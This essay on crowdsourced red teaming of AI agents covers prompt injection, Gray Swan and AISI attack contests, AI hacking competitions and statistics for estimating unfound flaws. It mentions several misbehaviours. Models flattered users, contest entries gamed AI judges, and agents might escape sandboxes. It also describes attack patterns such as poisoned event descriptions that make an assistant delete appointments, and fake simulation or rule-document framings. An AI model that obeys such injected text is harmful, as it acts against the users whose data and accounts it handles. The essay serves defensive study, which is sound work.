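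A failure of an AI model has no faulty line of code to correct, and of all the differences from software, this one most weakens the case for testing by a crowd. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an old attack on websites that keep their information in a database. The attacker types a database command into a form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. A developer can block the words "ignore previous instructions", but there are endless ways to say the same thing. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

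Unwanted behaviour can be just as hard to trace. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which had each looked like an improvement, had together caused the flattery. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model, losing whatever the update had improved.

Some flaws in conventional technology are just as hard to fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) mentions Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet, which is too widespread to replace. Engineers deal with such flaws by blocking known attacks and adding further layers of defence. In OpenBSD, by contrast, each fix removed a flaw permanently, so Ozment and Schechter could see the number of old flaws fall. If a developer only blocks the wording in each report, an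 AI model may be almost as easy to attack after a hundred reports as it was before. The reports are still useful if the developer learns from them which kinds of attack work and limits the damage. David C recommends, for example, that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would.

Models from different developers may share a flaw. Heartbleed affected a great many websites, but they all used the same library, so one corrected version would serve them all. AI developers have no common component to replace. When the workshop's organisers tried the clinicians' prompts on models other than the ones that had first failed, the same flaw appeared in 62 of 103 cases, though only 4 of the 14 flaws first found in other models appeared in GPT-4o. Sinha and colleagues describe a more serious case. Researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told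 OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Shared flaws make each tester more valuable, because one report can help several companies if it reaches them all, but they also mean that careless publication gives attackers several targets at once.

Finally, AI models change quickly. Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for over seven years, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. When the organisers of the clinicians' workshop repeated its prompts two to four months later, 27 of 37 flaws appeared again in the same model. The developers had not necessarily fixed the other ten. Chance probably explains some of the disappearances, since only 7 of 11 flaws came back in the two models with published weights, which do not change once downloaded.

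It can be hard to tell which model a tester used. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, while most reporting forms record only the model's name. Rapid change also weakens the case for a single large event, because the product tested may no longer exist by the time anyone publishes the results. A standing programme works much better, since outsiders can test each new version as it appears.

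### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues think these differences are real but do not justify a separate discipline. They argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of the red teaming that security experts have practised for decades. An AI product consists of a model surrounded by ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest, so testing only one part gives a false picture. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming, in which no cyber paper described an attack on an AI component and no AI paper described scanning a system for weaknesses or attacking its ordinary software.

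Sinha and colleagues also think that AI researchers have neglected some useful cybersecurity habits. Before a cyber red team starts, it agrees with its host on what it may attack, what it must leave alone and who will report the results. It also decides which attackers it is imitating and what they want. Without that step, researchers may work hard on a jailbreak that extracts information anyone could find with a web search. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI creates new risks, and they advise security teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or other experts where necessary.

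Three of the seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home to CERT, one of the oldest centres for coordinating reports of software flaws. They have long experience of how the existing institutions work and a professional interest in extending them to AI. Their paper also presents the opposing view that AI should have separate reporting centres and bounties, because the habits of cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

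*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 82% of the vendors had no policy specific to AI. The paper interprets this as a sign that vendors expect their existing rules to cover AI flaws, though some may not have considered the question.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for a much broader practice. They object that current red teams concentrate on making a finished model misbehave. They think a red team should start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and whom the product might harm. It should include ethicists, policy experts and people who know the setting where the system will be used. It should also consider slow effects, such as changes in how users behave or what work people do, which no single model answer would reveal. They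 too want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but admit that its methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and are so closely tied to society.

The two views differ most over harm that involves no attacker. Radware's theft of data from an inbox was a cyberattack, and a security team would know how to investigate it. But ChatGPT began flattering people without being attacked, and the clinicians assumed that everyone asking the questions meant well. Imitating an attacker would not have exposed either problem. The cybersecurity view is therefore stronger for AI agents, which handle private data and can take actions that an attacker wants. It is less useful when an ordinary user is harmed while using the product as intended, and adding experts to a security team will help only if somebody first thinks to look for that kind of harm.

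Many individual practices can be judged without settling that dispute:

| Practice in software | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on scope and rules before a test | Yes | Testers and developers need to know what they may do, whatever the system |
| Limiting what a compromised component can do | Yes | It matters more, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix |
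| Imitating realistic attackers | Yes, for attacks | Harm to well-meaning users needs other methods |
| Listing the steps that reproduce a bug | With changes | Reports should also give the model's version, how the tester reached it and how many attempts succeeded |
| Cataloguing flaws one by one | With changes | Sinha and colleagues would record each lasting weakness as a class, and each specific form of the attack as a separate vulnerability |
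| Coordinated disclosure | With changes | Several developers may need the same report, and repairs may take longer |
| Retesting after a repair | With changes | Testers should reword the prompt, repeat it many times and try it again on new versions |
| Accepting one successful test as proof | No | The same prompt may fail on the next attempt |
| Closing a report for good once a patch is out | Often not | The patch may block one wording and leave the cause |
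| Taking a fall in reports as a sign that few flaws remain | No | This was doubtful even for software, and an AI model may change before anyone can measure a trend |

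## What have open attack contests found?

Gray Swan's contests for breaking AI agents are among the largest trials of community testing. The company held one in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. A later Gray Swan contest, whose results appeared in March 2026, dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 newer models and succeeded 8,648 times.

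Every model in both contests failed many times, which is not surprising after so many attempts. The results are more useful for comparing models and finding attacks that work widely, but the percentages are easy to misread.

### How a contest works

In a contest scenario, the agent has a job, some rules and a set of tools, and participants try to make it do one specific thing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes several scenarios from the spring 2025 contest. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. It is allowed to open only the current user's record, and the participant has to talk it into revealing someone else's. In another, a user has asked a calendar assistant to find a fitness event for the weekend. The participant never speaks to the assistant and controls only the description of one event in its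 search results. They have to use that description to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

The tools are simulated, so attacks don't affect anyone's real appointments. Participants submit attacks through a web page and see the agent's reply immediately, so they can revise them and try again.

Organisers hide the models' names. In the injection contest, the website gave each participant a different random set of names for the models and preselected the model whose name came first alphabetically. Participants therefore couldn't concentrate their attacks on a famous model or one they had heard was weak. Hiding the names also lets developers enter unreleased models, as several did in the spring contest. Seven of the 22 models in that contest's published results remain anonymous at their developers' request.

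Most of the judging is automatic because 1.8 million chats are too many for people to read. In the spring contest, a program checked outcomes that could be verified automatically, such as whether the clerk had opened the wrong record. If success depended on what the agent wrote, three language models judged the conversation by majority vote. Participants could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI.

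Appeals correct only wrongly rejected entries, because participants have no reason to appeal when a failed attack is counted as a success. Zou and colleagues reviewed some accepted entries and found several that had satisfied the judges without doing what the scenario asked. One agent was forbidden to speak French, and a participant got credit for making it repeat a single French word that is almost the same in English. In another scenario, participants had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but one convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the price seem fair. Zou and colleagues don't estimate how common such entries were, so an unknown share of the 62,000 successes is false. They did use a stricter judge to select attacks for a permanent benchmark.

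The prizes in the spring contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a particular model. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people won money, and the ten best were also offered fast-tracked job interviews at the company and AISI.

The organisers then have to decide who gets the attacks, because publishing them all gives criminals a tested collection and publishing none benefits only the sponsors. After the spring contest, the sponsoring laboratories received the full set. After the injection contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. The public got the simulated environments and 95 attacks that had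 worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model.

Microsoft was more open with an earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, where people tried to get instructions past the defences of a simulated email assistant. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The organisers published all 208,095 distinct attacks, from 839 participants, with the paper *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

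### What counts as an attempt

In the injection contest, each attempt, or "chat", consisted of one attack and the reply to it. The participant could then submit the attack for judging or discard it. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of chats, or 12.8% of submissions.

The lower figure is the better guide to how often attacks got through, because it covers all attacks. The higher one covers only attacks that participants believed had worked, and the judges rejected seven out of eight of those. Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats throughout, and their rates for individual models ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true rates may be slightly higher, because nobody judged the chats that participants chose not to submit.

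The figures for the spring contest are less consistent. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.5%. Gray Swan's results for each model support the lower figure. They add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, with rates from 1.47% to 6.49%. On those figures, the average over all chats can't be 12.7%.

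Zou and colleagues must have calculated their average some other way, which they do not explain. They may have divided by submissions, which would fit with the 12.8% in the injection contest, or averaged the rates for each scenario, so that an easy scenario with few chats counted as much as a hard one with many. Indirect attacks probably worked better than direct ones, since both figures come from the same table, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

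| | Spring 2025 contest | Injection contest (published March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a trial round |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Chats | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of chats | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Successes as a share of submissions | Not reported | 12.8% |
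| Lowest and highest rate for a model, by chats | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

The 12.7% and 3.2% figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that agents became four times as safe in a year. Even the two comparable figures, 3.5% and 3.2%, aren't reliable evidence about progress, because the people, models and tasks were all different.

The definition of success had changed too. In most scenarios of the injection contest, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and said nothing to the user that gave it away. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and its reply met the other conditions in 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met them in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. The published rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed, even though the harm was still done, so the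 agents took the harmful action between two and four times as often as those rates.

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the success rate per attempt than about whether any attempt eventually works. Only one in every 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Selected attacks do much better than the average contest entry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten tries and 63% in a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The much lower result for a hundred attempts suggests that the model resists almost every attack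 on some tasks and fails quickly on others.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and tried them on the other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on the weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Of those that had worked on Qwen, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring contest.

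Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the attacks on robust models exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. They may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if attacks simply differed in strength and models in resistance, because the strongest attacks would then beat most models whatever the mechanism.

Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some of these attacks were in effect designed for several models at once. The results are also noisy. Many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, although at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models.

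Still, with a gap this large, the most useful attacks for most developers to study are the ones that beat a competitor's best model. But after the injection contest, each laboratory received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so Google would not have received the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, many of which worked on Gemini. The two government institutes have the full data and could warn developers about shared weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions using the data to improve its own tests and the design of later contests.

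More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science exam, but attackers' success rates against them were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across all 13 models, those with higher exam scores had slightly lower attack success rates, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the spring contest, attackers succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.58%) than against the much smaller GPT-4o (2.41%). Zou and colleagues found only a limited link between a model's robustness and its size or capability. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's capability.

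### Few people, many successes

For OpenBSD, a falling number of reports was evidence that searchers were running out of old flaws to find. In the injection contest, by contrast, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, without flattening towards the end.

This is less bad than it sounds. Unlike in OpenBSD, nobody fixed flaws during the contest, so an attack that worked at the start would probably still work at the end. Several successes could also exploit the same flaw, because the organisers deleted exact copies but counted an attack again if a few words were changed. For some models, the line became steeper just after somebody discovered a widely effective attack, presumably because people reused it.

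Automated tools have the same problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with new attacks. The version trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, apparently because that collection consisted mostly of a few tricks reworded. Such repetition also explains why each success costs so little. The spring contest's prize pool came to less than $3 per success, whereas Hack the Pentagon paid hackers roughly $500 for each valid, unique report. Estimating how quickly *distinct* flaws run out requires a statistical model of discovery as well as a count.

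Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group had 63 attacks, all of which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation the attacker controlled. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks in other groups imitated official documents that replaced the agent's rules, or put the attacker's instruction after harmless text. Four of the groups each came from a different person, and the fifth came from nine people.

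The choice of tactic seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The researchers had an AI model label every attempt with one or more of 27 tactics, such as impersonating someone in authority or faking the agent's own reasoning. Success rates for 24 of the 27 were between 3.0% and 4.3%. This is only weak evidence that skill matters more than the choice of tactic, because a typical attempt combined four tactics, which would partly average out the differences between them.

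Participation was just as lopsided. The 50 most active people, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. In the spring contest, the top five each finished with 924 distinct successes. That equals 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, so they had probably broken every combination that counted.

A developer who wanted to hire the best 50 attackers instead of running an open contest would have difficulty identifying them beforehand. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Few companies would have recruited a lawyer for the job. The contests give developers a good reason to hold open trials from time to time, if only to find such people, but less reason to think that a thousand more casual participants would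 have found much that the regulars missed.

### What the contests leave out

Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. In the injection contest, they could read the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew which action they had to trigger, including details such as an email's identifier. A real attacker would have to guess or discover this information. The organisers had also asked the developers to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs.

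For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. This slightly overstates the results, because participants had three weeks and a $40,000 prize pool, and a criminal gang or a government could spend much more time and money. Participants also had only one chance to influence the agent in each chat, so the contest didn't test attackers who plant several instructions over time and adapt to the agent's responses.

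Other choices could have raised or lowered the rates. Most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that users can turn on. In the later tests, attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, so reasoning may help, but nobody tested the other models both ways. Attackers also succeeded less often in the more realistic scenarios. They succeeded in 2.5% of chats in the coding tasks, which used real projects and records of real sessions, and in 4.8% of chats in scenarios where an agent used simulated tools for areas such as shopping and health care. The researchers think the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training material.

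The percentages are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how often real agents will fail. The ranking looks fairly reliable, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the models with more attackers did not have higher rates. But a model with a low rate can still be unsafe, because someone who can send the same email to 10,000 agents may be satisfied with a success rate of 0.5%.

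### Better models and fewer attackers

Models have become much harder to hijack since these contests. Gray Swan and its partners turned attacks from the injection contest into a benchmark, which the Japanese site TechFeed describes as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. This replaced the benchmark from the spring contest, which had become too easy for Anthropic's models. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, released in summer 2026. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.5% and 0.2% of the time. In September, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the same benchmark.

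The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's own software, no attack on the browser version of Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a big improvement, but "solved" is too strong, because zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets.

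A more serious weakness of the Gray Swan benchmark is that its attacks are old. People wrote them to beat the models of 2025, and Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and received the attacks on its own models. CAISI points out that real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences. A model can therefore do very well on the benchmark and still fail against new attacks, and the way to find out is to hold another contest.

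In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week until November 2. When Gray Swan started its contests in September 2024, participants mostly attacked chatbots. They often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes, and a clever participant could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more preparation and technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn at the launch that fewer people were now both able and willing to do it.

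About 15,000 people belong to Gray Swan's online community. Fredrikson said the number had not fallen, but would have without a lot of work to keep people interested. Gray Swan sells testing by skilled attackers, so it gains if customers think such attackers are scarce. Participation fell from almost 2,000 in one contest to 464 in a later one, which fits his claim, but the later contest was also shorter and had less than a quarter of the prize money.

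If the pool is shrinking, the argument for variety is weaker. Advocates want people from many professions and countries, but those who still succeed may increasingly be specialists with similar training. Gray Swan has added beginner exercises, which stay open between contests, and certificates that people can show to employers. Fredrikson thinks a non-technical undergraduate could still become competent without years of experience.

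More capable agents also make the contests riskier, because an agent might escape its simulated environment. Gray Swan has outsiders try to break out of these environments before a contest, and watches for signs that an agent has escaped. Its rules require a person to be in charge of each agent. Anyone who ignores an agent doing something it shouldn't is banned from that contest and later ones.

### Contests that draw out hacking ability

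Developers and governments also want to know how much damage a criminal could do with a model. Contests can help measure this by having participants use the model to attack something else and compete to get the best performance out of it, which researchers call *elicitation*.

A single team can badly underestimate what a model can do. Petrov and Volkov (2025) give two examples in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Meta reported that models succeeded at one kind of hacking task 5% of the time and at a harder kind 24% of the time. Researchers at Google's Project Zero raised these figures to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the software around the model. On a separate set of hacking exercises, the success rate had been at most 40% before a different team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise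 mentions reports that outsiders got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents. In these "capture the flag" events, each challenge contains a hidden string of text that players can reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness. The smaller event lasted 48 hours, with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best agent finished 20th. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge.

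The larger event was harder for the agents. More than 8,000 human teams registered. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top tenth. From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical human participant one hour. They describe this as solving such challenges "reliably", which is too strong a word for a 50% success rate.

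The two events differed in whether the crowd was needed. In the smaller one, Palisade's own entry, an ordinary copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with instructions for this kind of competition, also solved 19 challenges and finished one place behind the winner. The winning team, CAI, had spent about 500 hours on its agent, and another outsider reached the same score after 17 hours. Outside help added almost nothing in this event, partly because the challenges were too easy to separate the best agents.

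In the larger event, CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's best agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges involved connecting to another machine, which Palisade had not built its software to do. If Palisade had relied on its own agents, it would have estimated AI's ability in that competition at a quarter of what CAI achieved. This is the study's strongest evidence for crowdsourcing, though it comes from one outside team and a limitation that Palisade could have fixed.

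Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for hacking, and none accepted. Two other teams accepted invitations, one from a leading AI laboratory and one from a group of researchers. CAI's team was not invited but contacted Palisade itself, so an event restricted to invited teams would have missed the best agent in both competitions.

The scores are now out of date. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built for testing hacking ability. When entrants solve nearly every challenge, as they did in Palisade's smaller event, the best entrant's result sets only a lower bound on a model's capability. Organisers therefore now need much harder challenges as well as more teams.

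## How much does each extra tester add?

A small group of regulars made most of the successful attacks in the injection contest, so the number of testers is a poor guide to what they will find. Bug bounty programmes provide a better record, because their platforms log who reported each flaw, when, and whether anyone had reported it before. In 2017, Thomas Maillart and colleagues used the records of 35 programmes on HackerOne to model how quickly a single researcher runs out of flaws to find.

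### Why one researcher runs out of flaws

In the model, each further find is less likely than the last by a constant factor, β, which lies between 0 and 1. A researcher who has just reported a flaw has a chance β of finding a second, a chance β² of getting as far as a third, and so on. The expected number of further finds is the sum of these chances:

β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β)

If β is 0.8, the chances of finding each further flaw are 80%, 64%, 51% and so on. These add up to 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a researcher can expect to find at most four more flaws after the first, however long they carry on. A newcomer with different skills starts again at the beginning of the series. Five such researchers who each find a first flaw can expect to find 25 in total, as long as they don't find the same ones. Under this model, adding different people is therefore better than buying more hours from one person,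 as we would also expect from Raymond's argument about varied tools and habits.

Higher pay can't easily make up the difference. With β at 0.8, a programme would have to raise its reward by 25% for each further find to keep the expected payment constant, and the tenth find would pay more than seven times as much as the first. Maillart and colleagues concluded that researchers have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found.

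But the formula is very sensitive to β. A researcher with a β of 0.95 can expect 19 further finds, almost as many as five researchers at 0.8, so one exceptional researcher may find as much as several ordinary ones. The top 7% of bounty hunters account for nearly 40% of valid reports, according to a figure cited in *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng's 2021 study of HackerOne's data.

Google's experience also suggests that who joins matters more than how many people join. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of distinct vulnerabilities found each month then rose by about 37%, although the number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed. Much of the increase came from a small group of unusually productive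 newcomers, while established researchers turned to more valuable flaws. A stricter statistical test found no clear jump in the overall total when rewards went up, so the higher rewards may not explain all of the increase. The evidence that they had an effect is stronger for flaws in the most sensitive systems.

Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many researchers enrolled received more than twice as many reports, which Sridhar and Ng take as support for Linus's law. This doesn't show that the thousandth researcher adds more than the hundredth, because a company with a lot of poorly tested software gives people more to find and probably attracts more of them for that reason. Larger crowds also bring more invalid reports. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes engage on average 3.5 times as many hackers as invitation-only ones but receive roughly ten times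 as many invalid reports.

### Why reports fall as a programme ages

In the 35 programmes, the rate of reports fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth month as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth. The rate falls steeply at first, then slowly enough that the total number of reports never levels off, growing by about half each time the programme's age doubles.

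Sridhar and Ng had more data, with over 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to 2020. They estimated that a programme older than three-quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them, a large difference given that the median programme received four. They got this figure by comparing each programme with its own earlier months, which is the better way to tell whether its flaws are getting harder to find. When they compared different programmes with each other, the effect was much smaller and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The 2.56 figure may still understate the decline, because they had no record of when companies opened new software to testing, which would have given researchers new flaws to report.

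As with OpenBSD, fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to older ones, which suggests that some researchers had left. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect. They also objected that cause and effect could run the other way, since companies might join the platform because existing programmes were getting many reports.

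If success attracted new programmes, old programmes would get more reports when new ones arrived, so that objection can't explain why Maillart and colleagues saw fewer. When Sridhar and Ng corrected for the problem, their estimate of the drop in reports got larger, but it also became so imprecise that the true drop could have been zero. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in customers believing that new programmes don't reduce the reports they receive. New programmes plausibly draw researchers away from old ones, but neither study is conclusive.

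### Estimating what nobody has found

A developer would rather know how many flaws remain than how many reports came in, and duplicate reports offer a way to estimate this. If nearly every report describes something new, testers have probably found only a small part of what is there. If most reports are duplicates, they have probably found most of what they are able to find. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed. One of their most popular formulas, Chao1, is named after the statistician Anne Chao:

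minimum total = observed flaws + f1²/(2 × f2)

Here f1 is the number of flaws reported exactly once, and f2 the number reported exactly twice. Suppose testers have reported 120 different flaws, 60 of them once and 20 twice. The formula adds 60²/(2 × 20) = 90 unfound flaws, for a total of at least 210, so the testers have found at most 57% of the flaws.

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show where the formula comes from. If every flaw is equally easy to find and testers report each one λ times on average, the Poisson distribution, a standard model of rare events, gives two ratios. The number of flaws reported once is λ times the number never reported, and the number reported twice is λ/2 times the number reported once. In the example, 60 flaws were reported once and 20 were reported twice, so λ/2 is one-third and λ is two-thirds.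 The number never reported is then 60 divided by two-thirds, or 90.

If all the flaws were equally easy to find, testers would have reported only about five of them three times or more. In the example they reported 40 that often, so some flaws must be much easier to find than others. The formula therefore gives a minimum, because very hard flaws add to the number unfound but rarely appear among those reported once or twice. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, simple formulas of this kind tended to give estimates that were too low when the population was varied and the sample contained only 1–5% of it.

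The related Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. It is f1, the number of flaws reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. If the 120 flaws came from 400 reports, the chance is 60/400, or 15%.

### How bounties distort the estimate

These formulas assume that the set of flaws stays the same during the search, that testers work independently, and that someone correctly recognises when two reports describe the same flaw. Bounty programmes break all three assumptions.

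Testers copy one another. They read published reports, try the same tricks elsewhere and use the same tools. If copying adds a second report to 20 of the 60 flaws reported once, f1 falls to 40 and f2 rises to 40. The estimated total drops from 210 to 140, although nobody has found a new flaw or fixed an old one.

Payment rules, by contrast, raise the estimate. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so a tester who suspects that someone else has already reported it has little reason to write it up. If ten of the 20 flaws found twice are recorded only once, f1 becomes 70, f2 becomes 10, and the estimate rises to 365. Quick repairs have a similar effect, because nobody can rediscover a flaw that the developer has removed.

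Mistakes in matching reports can also inflate the estimate. If triage staff treat two wordings of one jailbreak as separate flaws, they count two flaws reported once each instead of one flaw reported twice. Biologists have this problem when errors in reading DNA produce false species, most of which appear only once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes estimating the true number of species seen once instead of using the raw count.

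A developer can't tell from the counts alone which of these errors is larger. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried similar methods on a problem with a known answer: how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its incomplete logs. The method gives a range that should include the true number 95% of the time. In one set of tests, it met that rate when exact labels linked the records of each action, but the range included the true number only 40% of the time when the researcher matched records by what the action did. In another experiment, two logs that tended to fail together gave a correct range in 10 of 277 runs. Adding the final state of the system, a different kind of record, raised that to 269. Nothing in the bad estimates showed that they were wrong. Although testers differ from logs, two people who use the same tool will also miss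 many of the same flaws.

An estimate based on a bounty's ordinary reports therefore deserves little trust. A developer could get a better one by giving several teams the same fixed version of a model, keeping them apart and paying each team for everything it finds, including flaws that other teams also find. Software researchers have used similar methods since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after colleagues inspect a document. In one experiment described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document before the inspection, so they could compare their estimates with the actual number of defects. AI developers could plant flaws in a test model for the same purpose. The main practical obstacle is the number of people needed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*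 (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors.

### Small chances, repeated many times

People who attack AI models can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. The lowest rate for any model in the injection contest was 0.5% per attempt. If the attempts were independent, the earlier formula for rare failures would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 139 attempts and a 95% chance in 598. At the highest rate, 8.5%, an even chance would take eight attempts. For an attacker with a script, making 139 attempts may be little harder than making eight.

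Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Imagine a model that never fails on nine tasks out of ten and fails 5% of the time on the tenth. Its average failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks a new task at random for each attempt still has an even chance of success after 139 attempts. But an attacker limited to a single random task has at most a 10% chance, however many times they try. Claude Opus 4.5 seems closer to the second case, since repeated attempts against it succeeded much less often than independent ones would have.

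Older models had fewer safe tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a test of 19 models using selected attacks from the spring 2025 contest. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attempts raised the success rate to nearly 100% for most models, which is roughly what we would expect if the attempts were independent.

Attackers also learn as they go. A contestant who reads the model's reply and revises the attack has a better chance the next time, and one who has found a good trick can keep using it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, should count as one trial. A second trial would need someone to start from scratch.

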